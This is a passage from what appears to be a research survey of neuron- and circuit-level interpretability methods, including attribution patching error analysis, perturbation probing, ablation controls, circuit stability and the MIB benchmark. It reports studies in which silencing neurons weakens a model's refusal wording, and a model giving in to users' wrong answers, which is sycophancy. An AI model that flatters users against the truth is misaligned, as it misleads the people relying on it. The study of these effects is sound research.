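They tested the method on two kinds of image model and on GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG to find the circuits. Reusing stored passes kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On three language tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38–75% fewer edges, but the researchers tuned *p* and τ for each task and reported the best settings. They expect the method to work on larger language models but haven't tried it.

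Certification doesn't show that a unit drives anything. If the underlying search ranks neurons by how much their activations differ, it will select the inert neuron A every time, and A will be certified. The method can also exclude useful backups. If the search picks D on half of the subsets and E on the other half, the method abstains on both, and the certified circuit loses the 2 points that either could have supplied.

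### From heads and layers to neurons

According to Mueller and colleagues, the nodes of a language model circuit are usually attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so few circuits are made of individual neurons. If a circuit for Qwen3-4B includes the feed-forward layer of block 20, it includes all 9,728 of that layer's neurons as a single node. Adolfi and colleagues' theory and Hadad and colleagues' digit classifiers do have individual neurons as nodes, but in much simpler networks.

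A coarse circuit can still narrow the search. If it contains five of the 36 feed-forward layers, 48,640 of the 350,208 neurons remain, and patching them one by one takes about a seventh of the compute. Gradient methods benefit little, since a backward pass already scores all the neurons together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the EAP formula to components instead of edges, which for a single neuron is the same as attribution patching.

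Narrowing the search this way can also discard neurons that matter. If one neuron in a layer adds 3 to *F* and another subtracts 3, patching the whole layer may leave *F* unchanged, and the search will prune the layer and both neurons. It could miss a refusal neuron because another neuron in the same layer cancels its effect on the chosen prompts.

Edges between heads and layers are more useful for explaining why a neuron is active, because they can show which attention heads carry information about a harmful word to the neuron's layer. If a faithful circuit consists almost entirely of attention heads, there is reason to expect that silencing feed-forward neurons will have little effect, however they are ranked.

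## Predicting whether the ranked neurons will matter

A circuit search can show that a behaviour depends mainly on attention rather than neurons, but it takes a lot of compute. Researchers have proposed checks that take less compute and can be run before silencing or patching anything. Some estimate how far a gradient score is from the real patching effect, and others estimate whether the behaviour depends on neurons at all. A researcher needs both, because gradient scores can be accurate for every neuron even when the fifty top-ranked neurons all have tiny effects.

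### The error in a gradient estimate

Attribution patching treats *F* as a straight line, and Zhang and Wang worked out what this leaves out. Suppose that a patch moves a neuron's activation from *a* to *a* + δ. Let *s* be the slope of *F* at *a*, and *q* the rate at which that slope changes. If the slope stayed the same, *F* would change by *s*δ. If it changes steadily, its average over the move is *s* + ½*q*δ, and multiplying this by δ gives a second term. In a real model *q* also varies along the way, which leaves a remainder:

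real change in *F* = *s*δ + ½*q*δ² + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error is the sum of the other two. If *q* changes by at most *L* per unit of activation, the remainder is no larger than *L*|δ|³/6. An attention head's output is a vector, so *q* becomes the Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, and the middle term becomes ½δᵀ*H*δ.

For example, let *F* = 2*a* − ¼*a*², and let the patch move *a* from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 1.5, so attribution patching predicts a change of 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope falls by 0.5 per unit of *a*, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.5) × 2² = −1. Adding this to the prediction gives 2, the exact change, because this *F* has no higher-order terms.

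Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the middle term with the estimate:

*R* = |½δᵀ*H*δ| / |estimate|

In the example, *R* is 1/3. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. To get the middle term without writing out the whole Hessian, one multiplies the gradient by δ and differentiates the result. With this Hessian-vector product, the whole calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the move into several equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each.

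The table gives their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
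| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. The patches there are so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the rest of the path, and the correction overshoots. Five steps brought the error slightly below its original level.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang don't explain why the error didn't shrink.

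The reliability score helps find individual mistakes. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 has a real effect of 0.77 on the sentences about John and Mary, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, a clear warning, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

It is less precise as a general warning of bad estimates. On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, it identified those that were wrong by more than 50% with an AUROC of 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. Excluding the quarter of units with the smallest patches raised the AUROC above 0.97.

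Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged units. On GPT-2 this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score is the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the scores already has every correction. The 28% therefore can't include computing the scores. Flagging saves computation only if the remedy takes more computation than the score, as the five-step correction or a real patch does.

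### Why neurons need less correction

Zhang and Wang also tested neurons, in models where each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single input. Patching the function's input or its output has the same effect on *F*, because the input determines the output, but the estimates of that effect differ a lot. On Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for the input and 6.2% for the output. The correction lowered the input error to 15.6% and the output error only to 6.1%. On Pythia-410M, it lowered the output error from 4.3% to 4.0%.

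These results count against Zhang and Wang's main explanation, that the error comes from later layers and hardly at all from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Moving the measurement to the other side of that nonlinearity removed most of the error. Zhang and Wang had ruled out the nonlinearity because its curvature didn't correlate with the curvature of *F*. But they left out the slope of *F* with respect to the neuron's output, so a neuron with a sharply curved response and no influence on *F* would have counted as evidence against the nonlinearity causing the error.

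For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, plain attribution patching is usually good enough. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, confirmed this on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. Across three tasks, the errors summed over a whole layer were 1.4–1.8% of the sum of the real effects. Five-step corrections to 256 neurons took about 169 seconds per layer, longer than the 53 to 125 seconds it took to patch all 14,336, which left no error.

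A remedy that takes less compute uses the fact that errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. The three researchers patched 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer, shifted every other estimate by the median error in that sample, and used another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. Both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction adds little for someone who wants only a short list.

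Some important neurons may still be missing from the list. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens when a neuron's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.05. They therefore run one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores.

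After patching the top-ranked units one by one, they also patch random subsets of all the others together to check for missed neurons. If patching one of these neurons alone would lower *F* by 3 points, the subsets that contain it will on average lower *F* by about 3 points more than those that don't, as long as the effects roughly add up. A few such tests can put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be. This check on the ranking came two years before perturbation probing, although it uses interventions and looks for neurons the ranking missed rather than useless ones it included.

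Curvature can't detect the problem with neuron C in the toy network. On the original prompt, C is on the flat part of its response, so its slope and curvature are both zero and the one-step correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the estimate is zero, which would flag C, but also A, D and E, whose estimates are correct. Five steps would recover 1.6 of C's 2 points.

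### Scoring the direct route to the output

Liu and colleagues introduced perturbation probing, which multiplies a neuron's coupling *c* by the change in the neuron's activation from the original prompt to the counterfactual. They average the unembedding weights for each of the two sets of tokens in *F* and subtract one average from the other, which gives a fixed direction *d* in the residual stream. A neuron's coupling is the dot product of *d* with its down-projection column.

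Suppose *F* is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", and a neuron's column raises "No" by 0.3 and lowers "Yes" by 0.1. Its coupling is 0.4. If its activation is 5 after a false statement and 1 after a true one, its score is 0.4 × (1 − 5) = −1.6. A neuron scores near zero if either its coupling or its change in activation is near zero, even if the other is large.

Ranking the neurons takes two forward passes per pair of prompts, and testing the ranking takes about 150 more. Liu and colleagues use 80 of these to silence the top neurons, in groups of five different sizes, on 16 prompts. They use the rest to patch the neurons' activations into the opposite kind of prompt, which tests whether the neurons are sufficient for the behaviour, and to restore the neurons' original values on the altered prompt.

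They tried the method on eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B. One was refusal. Silencing the top neurons for it weakened the usual refusal wording in some model families and had no effect in others. The table shows the other seven behaviours, with layers numbered from 0 to 35.

| Behaviour | What differs within a pair | Layers of the top 50 | Effect of silencing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false statements | true or false premise | 20–35 | *F* falls by 80% |
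| Choosing English or Chinese | language of the prompt | 32–35 | none |
| Recalling facts | the person or thing named | 34–35 | none |
| Reasoning step by step | complex or simple question | 34–35 | none |
| Arithmetic | a digit | 31–35 | none |
| Calling a tool | tool or no tool | 34–35 | none |
| Writing code | code or explanation | 34–35 | none |

The 80% may be too high for fifty neurons, since another table in the paper gives the same figure for 200. Even so, the contrast is striking, because every behaviour had a top fifty but ablating those neurons was useless for changing six of the eight behaviours.

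Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how models acquire behaviours. Fine-tuning on human feedback teaches a model to refuse and to contradict users, which goes against habits it learned from ordinary text, and they argue that a few neurons carry this opposition. They think the other six behaviours run through attention and the neurons only react. The division isn't clean, because they list tool use among the behaviours that fine-tuning does not oppose but write elsewhere that fine-tuning does oppose it on Qwen.

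A simpler explanation is that the score misses neurons that act indirectly. A neuron can directly affect the next-token logits only at the last token of the prompt, and *c* omits any effect it has at earlier tokens or through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that silencing early layers has large total effects but almost no direct ones. Ahmad and colleagues point out that reading a unit's contribution straight off the logits becomes less accurate further from the output, which they say is why researchers had found backup units only in late layers. In Liu and colleagues' six failures, all the top neurons are in the last five layers, as would be expected from a score that measures only direct effects.

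Other studies suggest that earlier neurons may matter. Han and colleagues greatly lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by patching the neurons that attribution patching ranked highest. They changed over a thousand neurons at a time and used harsher replacement values, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues ran gradient methods only on refusal, so running attribution patching on the six failed behaviours would show whether the neurons are unimportant or the score failed to identify them.

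The choice of *F* could also explain the failures. The method scores a choice between two kinds of first token, but a calculation or a program takes many tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tried stronger interventions on some of the failures, but silencing 200 neurons for factual recall made the model lose at most one of 16 answers, and amplifying the arithmetic neurons changed nothing.

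### The FFN/Skip ratio

A user of the method would want to know in advance which kind of behaviour they are dealing with. Liu and colleagues propose a ratio that takes a single forward pass:

FFN/Skip = |*d* · last feed-forward output| / |*d* · stream entering the last layer|

If the residual stream already contributes 10 to *F* when it reaches the last layer, and the last feed-forward layer adds 4, the ratio is 0.4. Silencing neurons is expected to work when the ratio is above 0.3, and attention is expected to control the behaviour when it is below 0.2. Across 13 models, the ratio for refusal explained 81% of the variance in how much silencing the top neurons lowered *F*.

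Liu and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds from these same results, and they don't report a test on new models. With 13 data points, an R² of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, and models from the same family are not fully independent. The relationship also has large exceptions, since Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B both lost 39% of *F* despite having ratios of 0.62 and 0.20.

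It is also unclear which version of the ratio produced the R² of 0.81. The formula contains only the feed-forward output, but Liu and colleagues describe the ratio in their discussion as covering everything the last layer adds, including through attention, and report an R² of only 0.52 for a feed-forward-only version. If the 0.81 belongs to the broader version, a high ratio could come from attention, which the ratio is supposed to rule out.

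Even as written, the formula puts the contribution of a neuron in layer 25 in the denominator, because that neuron adds to the stream that enters the last layer. A behaviour that depended entirely on neurons in layers 20 to 34 could therefore get a ratio near zero.

To help an auditor studying one model, the ratio would have to distinguish between that model's behaviours. Liu and colleagues report it for three of the eight behaviours on Qwen3-4B: 0.57 for refusal, 0.57 for correcting false statements and 0.20 for language. They publish no ratio for the other five failures. The line fitted for refusal also doesn't hold for correcting false statements. On Gemma-2-9B, silencing neurons had no effect on refusal but lowered the score for correcting false statements by 58%.

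A more direct way to predict the effect is to add up *c* × *a* for the top fifty neurons. The sum is the amount of *F* they contribute directly, and computing it needs no extra passes. If *F* is 10 and the sum is 0.2, silencing these neurons is unlikely to do much unless they also act through later layers. Liu and colleagues don't give these sums for the behaviours that failed.

Neurons that detect a behaviour well do not necessarily drive it. *H-Neurons* and its successors picked neurons by how well they predicted hallucination, and *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested this approach on medical questions. How strongly the neurons detected the behaviour did not predict the effect of intervening on them, and stronger interventions did not reliably change whether the answers were correct.

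### Twenty neurons and two kinds of mistake

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. They asked it factual questions and, once it had answered correctly, objected with a wrong answer ("Are you sure? I think …"). The model agreed with the wrong answer on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). After they silenced 20 neurons, it did so on none, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

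The same intervention made the model worse at correcting users. On 200 prompts that contained a false claim from the start, the model normally objected 51.5% of the time, but it never objected once just ten neurons were silenced. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model challenge whatever was just said, which is useful when the user is wrong but harmful when the model has just given the right answer.

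Doubling the activations of ten neurons had the opposite effect, raising the correction rate on false claims from 52% to 88%. Multiplying the activations by five made the text incoherent. If the neurons do control second-guessing, doubling their activations should also make the model give in more often when challenged, but Liu and colleagues report no test of this.

The ratio would not have singled out Qwen3.5-2B. It is 0.34 for that model, barely over the threshold, and 0.57 for Qwen3-4B, where silencing fifty neurons reduced giving in from 60% to 16.7%. How strongly a model separates true from false premises may be a better predictor. The difference in *F* was 2.6 on Qwen3.5-2B and 13.1 on Qwen3-4B, so the 2B model needed a much smaller change.

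Individual scores are a weak guide here too. Silencing one of the two most influential neurons changed the answer to one prompt, and silencing the other changed two, but silencing both changed five. That can happen even if their effects on *F* add up, because an answer changes only when *F* crosses zero. Liu and colleagues couldn't check whether the effects add up on this model because those of single neurons were too small to measure reliably.

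The behaviour seems more spread out in larger models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find where models represent it, then steered the models with the resulting directions. This work points to attention heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found a set of heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. It also silenced 16 feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time, and found that some promote agreement while others work against it. Neurons in a large model may therefore contribute to the behaviour even if no short list of them controls it.

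### Changing the language without the neurons

Language choice is Liu and colleagues' main example of a behaviour that doesn't depend on the top-ranked neurons. Silencing 200 of them produced no Chinese, but adding the direction *d* to the residual stream at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B switched the reply from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Adding *d* in the first few layers produced gibberish, and adding it after about layer 22 had no effect. So the method's output can be useful even when ablation fails, because *d* may still work.

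Adding a direction worked on only three of 19 models, and Liu and colleagues' advice on when to do it contradicts their results. They recommend it when the ratio is below 0.2, but they find that it works only when the ratio is between 0.3 and 1.1. For Qwen3-4B, the ratio for language is 0.20 in one table and 0.57 in the table of language-switching results. The second number may be for a different behaviour, but they don't say so. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio is 1.06 in two tables and 6.10 in a third.

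Qwen3.5-2B met their conditions on training languages and ratio but produced degenerate text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) later removed a language direction from the model while it was writing Chinese, which moved its output towards English, most strongly at the last layer. The model seems to have a usable language direction, so the earlier failure may have come from the choice of direction, layer or strength.

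The failed ablation also doesn't prove that neurons have no control over language. Silencing the neurons that react to English doesn't push the model towards writing Chinese. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) switched off the neurons for the input language in Llama-3.1-8B and activated those for another, which could force the model into the second language. Liu and colleagues' direction failed on that model.

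Broader evidence supports a diagnostic for steering by adding a direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and measures how accessible a concept is there. Across 24 concepts on five models, the highest value over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with how well steering worked. This measure also helped to choose the layer, with correlations of 0.63–0.92. It needs no training, but it makes predictions about directions, and a concept can be easy to steer without any small group of neurons controlling it.

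### Does perturbation probing meet the four requirements?

The ranking takes little compute by Liu and colleagues' definition, and is as task-specific as attribution patching. Its only causal evidence comes from the interventions that follow it, and these contradicted the ranking for most of the behaviours tested. The diagnosis is the new part but also the weakest, because it rests on thresholds chosen after the fact, a fit for one behaviour, and the three ratios published out of eight.

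Meeting the requirements would matter less if the method found better neurons. The table compares the method with integrated gradients by how much silencing each one's top neurons changed the refusal score. A more negative change is better.

| Model | FFN/Skip | IG, 10 neurons | Perturbation, 10 neurons | IG, 50 neurons | Perturbation, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | −2.1% | +4.5% | −29.8% | −29.2% |
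| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | −40.7% | −56.2% | −37.5% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | +4.5% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | −22.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

With fifty neurons, integrated gradients did better on four of the six models and tied on Qwen3.5-2B. The results with ten neurons are more even. Most of the study's detailed experiments use Qwen3-4B, the model on which the method has its largest advantage.

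The ratio doesn't predict which method will win. Integrated gradients won on the model with the highest ratio and, at fifty neurons, on the one with the lowest. Liu and colleagues write in one place that a higher ratio goes with a larger advantage for their method, and in another that the model family determines which method wins, regardless of the ratio. Their results fit the second claim better.

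Perturbation probing does have a practical advantage on large models, because it needs no gradients and so can run on weights compressed to as little as four bits each. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 72-billion-parameter model would need two GPUs for their method and at least 11 for integrated gradients.

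## Checking the result: controls, shared benchmarks and known answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from silencing the top-ranked neurons and measuring how far *F* falls. A large fall doesn't prove that the ranking found the right neurons, because silencing other neurons in the same layers might lower *F* as much, or the effect might hold only for the prompts used to produce the ranking. A claim about a set of neurons should pass six checks.

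| Check | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Repeat the ablation on new prompts, including new templates | The effect shrinks or reverses |
| Random neurons | Silence the same number of random neurons in the same layers | *F* falls almost as far |
| Dose-response curve | Move the neurons to their new values in several steps | *F* moves the wrong way, or changes only at extreme values |
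| Faithfulness and completeness | Keep only the circuit, then ablate only the circuit | The circuit preserves *F*, but so does the rest of the model |
| Side effects | Test other behaviours and ordinary text | They suffer about as much as the target |
| Resampling | Repeat the ranking on resampled prompts | Much of the list changes |

### Stronger controls for an ablation

The most active neurons are a better control than random neurons, which are easy to beat. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, silenced 0.5% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL to make it forget a text it had memorised. Silencing random neurons lowered the model's accuracy on that text by 0.5 percentage points. Silencing neurons chosen only for being active on the text lowered it by 29.5 points, and silencing neurons chosen by integrated gradients (IG) lowered it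 by 40.8. IG was about 80 times as effective as random selection, but choosing active neurons produced most of the same effect.

A dose-response curve doesn't have to be straight. In the toy network, moving neuron C from 4 towards 0 has no effect on *F* for the first three quarters of the way, because C is saturated. A change in the wrong direction is much harder to explain away. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports one in a repeat of Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons, on 20 prompts and one layer of 3,072 neurons. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the target word by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

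The same eight neurons also ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, so the lists were hardly specific to one fact. *Darkness Visible* explains both results by arguing that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that removing them lets through factual information from attention. It leaves open whether this also applies to BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied.

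Faithfulness and completeness have to go together because a faithful circuit can still leave out backups, as ACDC's did in the toy network. The usual formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness = (*F* of the circuit − *F* with everything ablated) / (*F* of the full model − *F* with everything ablated)

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit has the same *F* as the full model. The score can be badly misleading on single prompts. Suppose that on one prompt the full model's *F* is 5 above the ablated model's and the circuit's is 4.5 above it. Faithfulness is then 4.5/5 = 0.9. If the full model's *F* is only 0.1 above the ablated model's on another prompt, and the circuit's is 0.6 above it, faithfulness is 0.6/0.1 = 6, although the circuit's *F* again differs from the full model's by 0.5.

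In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), the score for one prompt about subject-verb agreement was 0.27 away from 1 with a circuit of 31 edges, and about 80 away with a larger circuit. The paper traced most of the extreme scores to prompts on which the full model's own effect, the denominator of the ratio, was close to zero. On those prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than usual, so it is worth reporting that gap alongside the ratio.

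Part of the pattern is real, though. A few important edges account for much of the model's preference when it is strong, but the contributions are spread more evenly when it is weak, so a circuit of the same size captures a smaller share.

### Would another sample give the same list?

A ranking averages scores over a limited set of prompts, so a different set might produce a different ranking. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, which scores connections with integrated gradients. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: sentences about John and Mary, subject-verb agreement, and sentences about the years of a war.

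Their main test was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets, found a circuit for each, and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

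| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8, or 89% of edges shared, for calling a circuit stable. The table's rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences. The agreement sentences produced some of the worst circuits, with errors of about 75% on the instruction-tuned Llama.

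Changing the settings had a larger effect. On that Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the war sentences. Their errors were almost the same, at 20% and 19%, but their reported Jaccard index of 0.086 means they shared only three edges. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find a unique circuit. On the John and Mary sentences, two gradient methods gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.071, or one shared edge. That result is less informative, because both circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts.

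Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For estimates from plain edge attribution patching (EAP), it was often larger than the mean. They conclude that stable circuits are hard to identify from a finite sample.

That seems too pessimistic for the strongest edges. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the uncertainty to a tenth of the standard deviation, so if an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, its average would be accurate to about 10%. Edges close to the cutoff can still move in and out of the circuit. The researchers acknowledge that these borderline edges may explain some of the instability, and that a stable core might exist. Reporting how often each neuron is selected across resamples would separate such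 a core from the rest.

Better scoring also helps. Wu and colleagues replaced the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with conductance, which weights each step of the path by how much the unit's activation changes. They prove that when *F* is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives the higher score to the branch with the larger patching effect, while IG sometimes doesn't. They tested both methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, with four separate samples of 1,000 prompts per task. The conductance circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were about as faithful.

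Resampling can't reveal that a result depends on wording all the samples share. When Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but this made the model favour singular verbs instead.

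This looks inconsistent with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. This may be because the earlier circuits come from averages over whole datasets, while these come from single prompts. An average over mixed templates can be stable even if no single template uses the whole circuit.

Wu and colleagues infer that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task has endless templates. They also tested models with very few nonzero weights, hoping this would force the models to use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates did overlap more, but in one comparison the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose to a similar extent. The inference still depends on overlap, but Makou and colleagues' circuits worked on each other's inputs despite their different structures.

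### MIB: four tasks, four models and two scores

Researchers who propose a method usually choose their own tests, which makes methods hard to compare. The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, uses the same prompts, counterfactuals and scoring for every method. Its four tasks are the John and Mary sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and the private John and Mary sentences use names that don't appear in the public data.

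The first half of the benchmark covers circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues compute two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

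CPR is better for finding units that promote a behaviour, and CMD is better for explaining everything the model does on the task. For example, a circuit that leaves out the units that work against the right answer may have a faithfulness of 1.4 at every size. Its CPR is then 1.4, which is excellent, but its CMD is 0.4 rather than 0 because it behaves differently from the model.

Both scores give little weight to very small circuits, because size is measured on a linear scale from 0 to 1 and circuits with at most 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of it. Two methods that differ only in their top few dozen units would get nearly the same score. A method that recovers nothing until it includes every edge gets a CMD of 0.75, because the calculation interpolates linearly between the results at 50% and 100%. Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75.

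Faithfulness also can't show whether a circuit contains the right edges. In an extra test modelled on an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the John and Mary task with a circuit they had fixed in advance. They scored methods on this model by AUROC, the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen | CMD: names, Llama | CMD: easy science, Llama | AUROC: known circuit |
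|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| The same with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
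| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

### What the circuit scores show

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with inputs on the path does best on average. Its lead in CMD is small, with an average of 0.07 over the eleven combinations of model and task, against 0.08 for plain EAP. When Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, they found plain attribution patching slightly ahead. EAP-IG has a clearer lead in CPR, where it beat EAP on all eleven combinations. On the John and Mary sentences in Gemma, EAP-IG scored 3.20 and EAP scored 1.29.

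*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) later found a similar result using CPR on anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons. It also held up better on instruction-tuned models. On one contrast, EAP's score for Llama fell from 0.958 to 0.840, while EAP-IG's stayed above 0.91.

Exact edge patching had mixed results, even though it measures the effects that the other two methods only estimate. It had the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen and did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once. They add that the learned mask, which does consider many edges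 together, wasn't the best method either.

Neither explanation accounts well for the AUROC of 0.28. Too few examples should make a ranking more random and move its score towards 0.5, but at 0.28, true edges usually ranked below false ones. The test is noisy, since random rankings scored 0.44 rather than the expected 0.5, and it covers only one task and one small model.

Other methods also rank differently when they are scored against the known circuit instead of by CMD. Information flow routes, which compares vectors and makes no interventions, had some of the worst CMD scores but matched EAP-IG with inputs at finding the true edges. Replacing activations with averages instead of counterfactual values gave EAP a much worse CMD on the GPT-2 sentences (0.29 against 0.03) but a slightly better AUROC (0.78 against 0.73). CMD favours counterfactual values partly because its evaluation uses them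 too, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so a method can do well because its search resembles the test.

Methods that rank whole nodes did poorly on CMD, but the benchmark's definition of size puts them at a disadvantage, because including a node counts as including all the edges that leave it. If an attention head feeds 100 later components and only three connections matter, a method that ranks edges can include just those three, while a method that ranks nodes has to include all 100. Ranking nodes did better on the colour questions in Llama. In the results that Arad and colleagues list, ranking nodes with IG gave a CPR of 1.87 there, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG.

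These results are also weak evidence about feed-forward neurons. Mueller and colleagues again use "neuron" for a coordinate of any hidden vector, and for a feed-forward layer they use the output vector and leave out the hidden units before the down-projection. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as hidden units for an equally good circuit, so a poor result for one kind of unit doesn't imply a poor result for the other.

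### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines. Three teams entered the circuit competition. Arad and colleagues report improvements from combining methods and from dropping unstable edges.

The strongest combination averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Compared with EAP-IG with inputs, it raised CPR on the John and Mary sentences from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen, but by only 0.03 on the colour questions. The team reported results for only these three cases.

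The team that used the bootstrap to remove edges whose signs changed tested its method on more models. The method's CMD was never more than 0.01 better than that of EAP-IG with inputs. On the colour questions in Llama, its CMD was much worse (0.45 against 0.14) but its CPR was better (1.22 against 1.05), so the ranking of methods again depends heavily on the score.

The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Like exact edge patching, this worked very well on GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02) and badly on Qwen (0.57), which is a reason for caution about any new method tested only on GPT-2 small. Arad and colleagues didn't compare running times, so the results don't show whether the gains were worth the extra computation.

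### Finding a known concept

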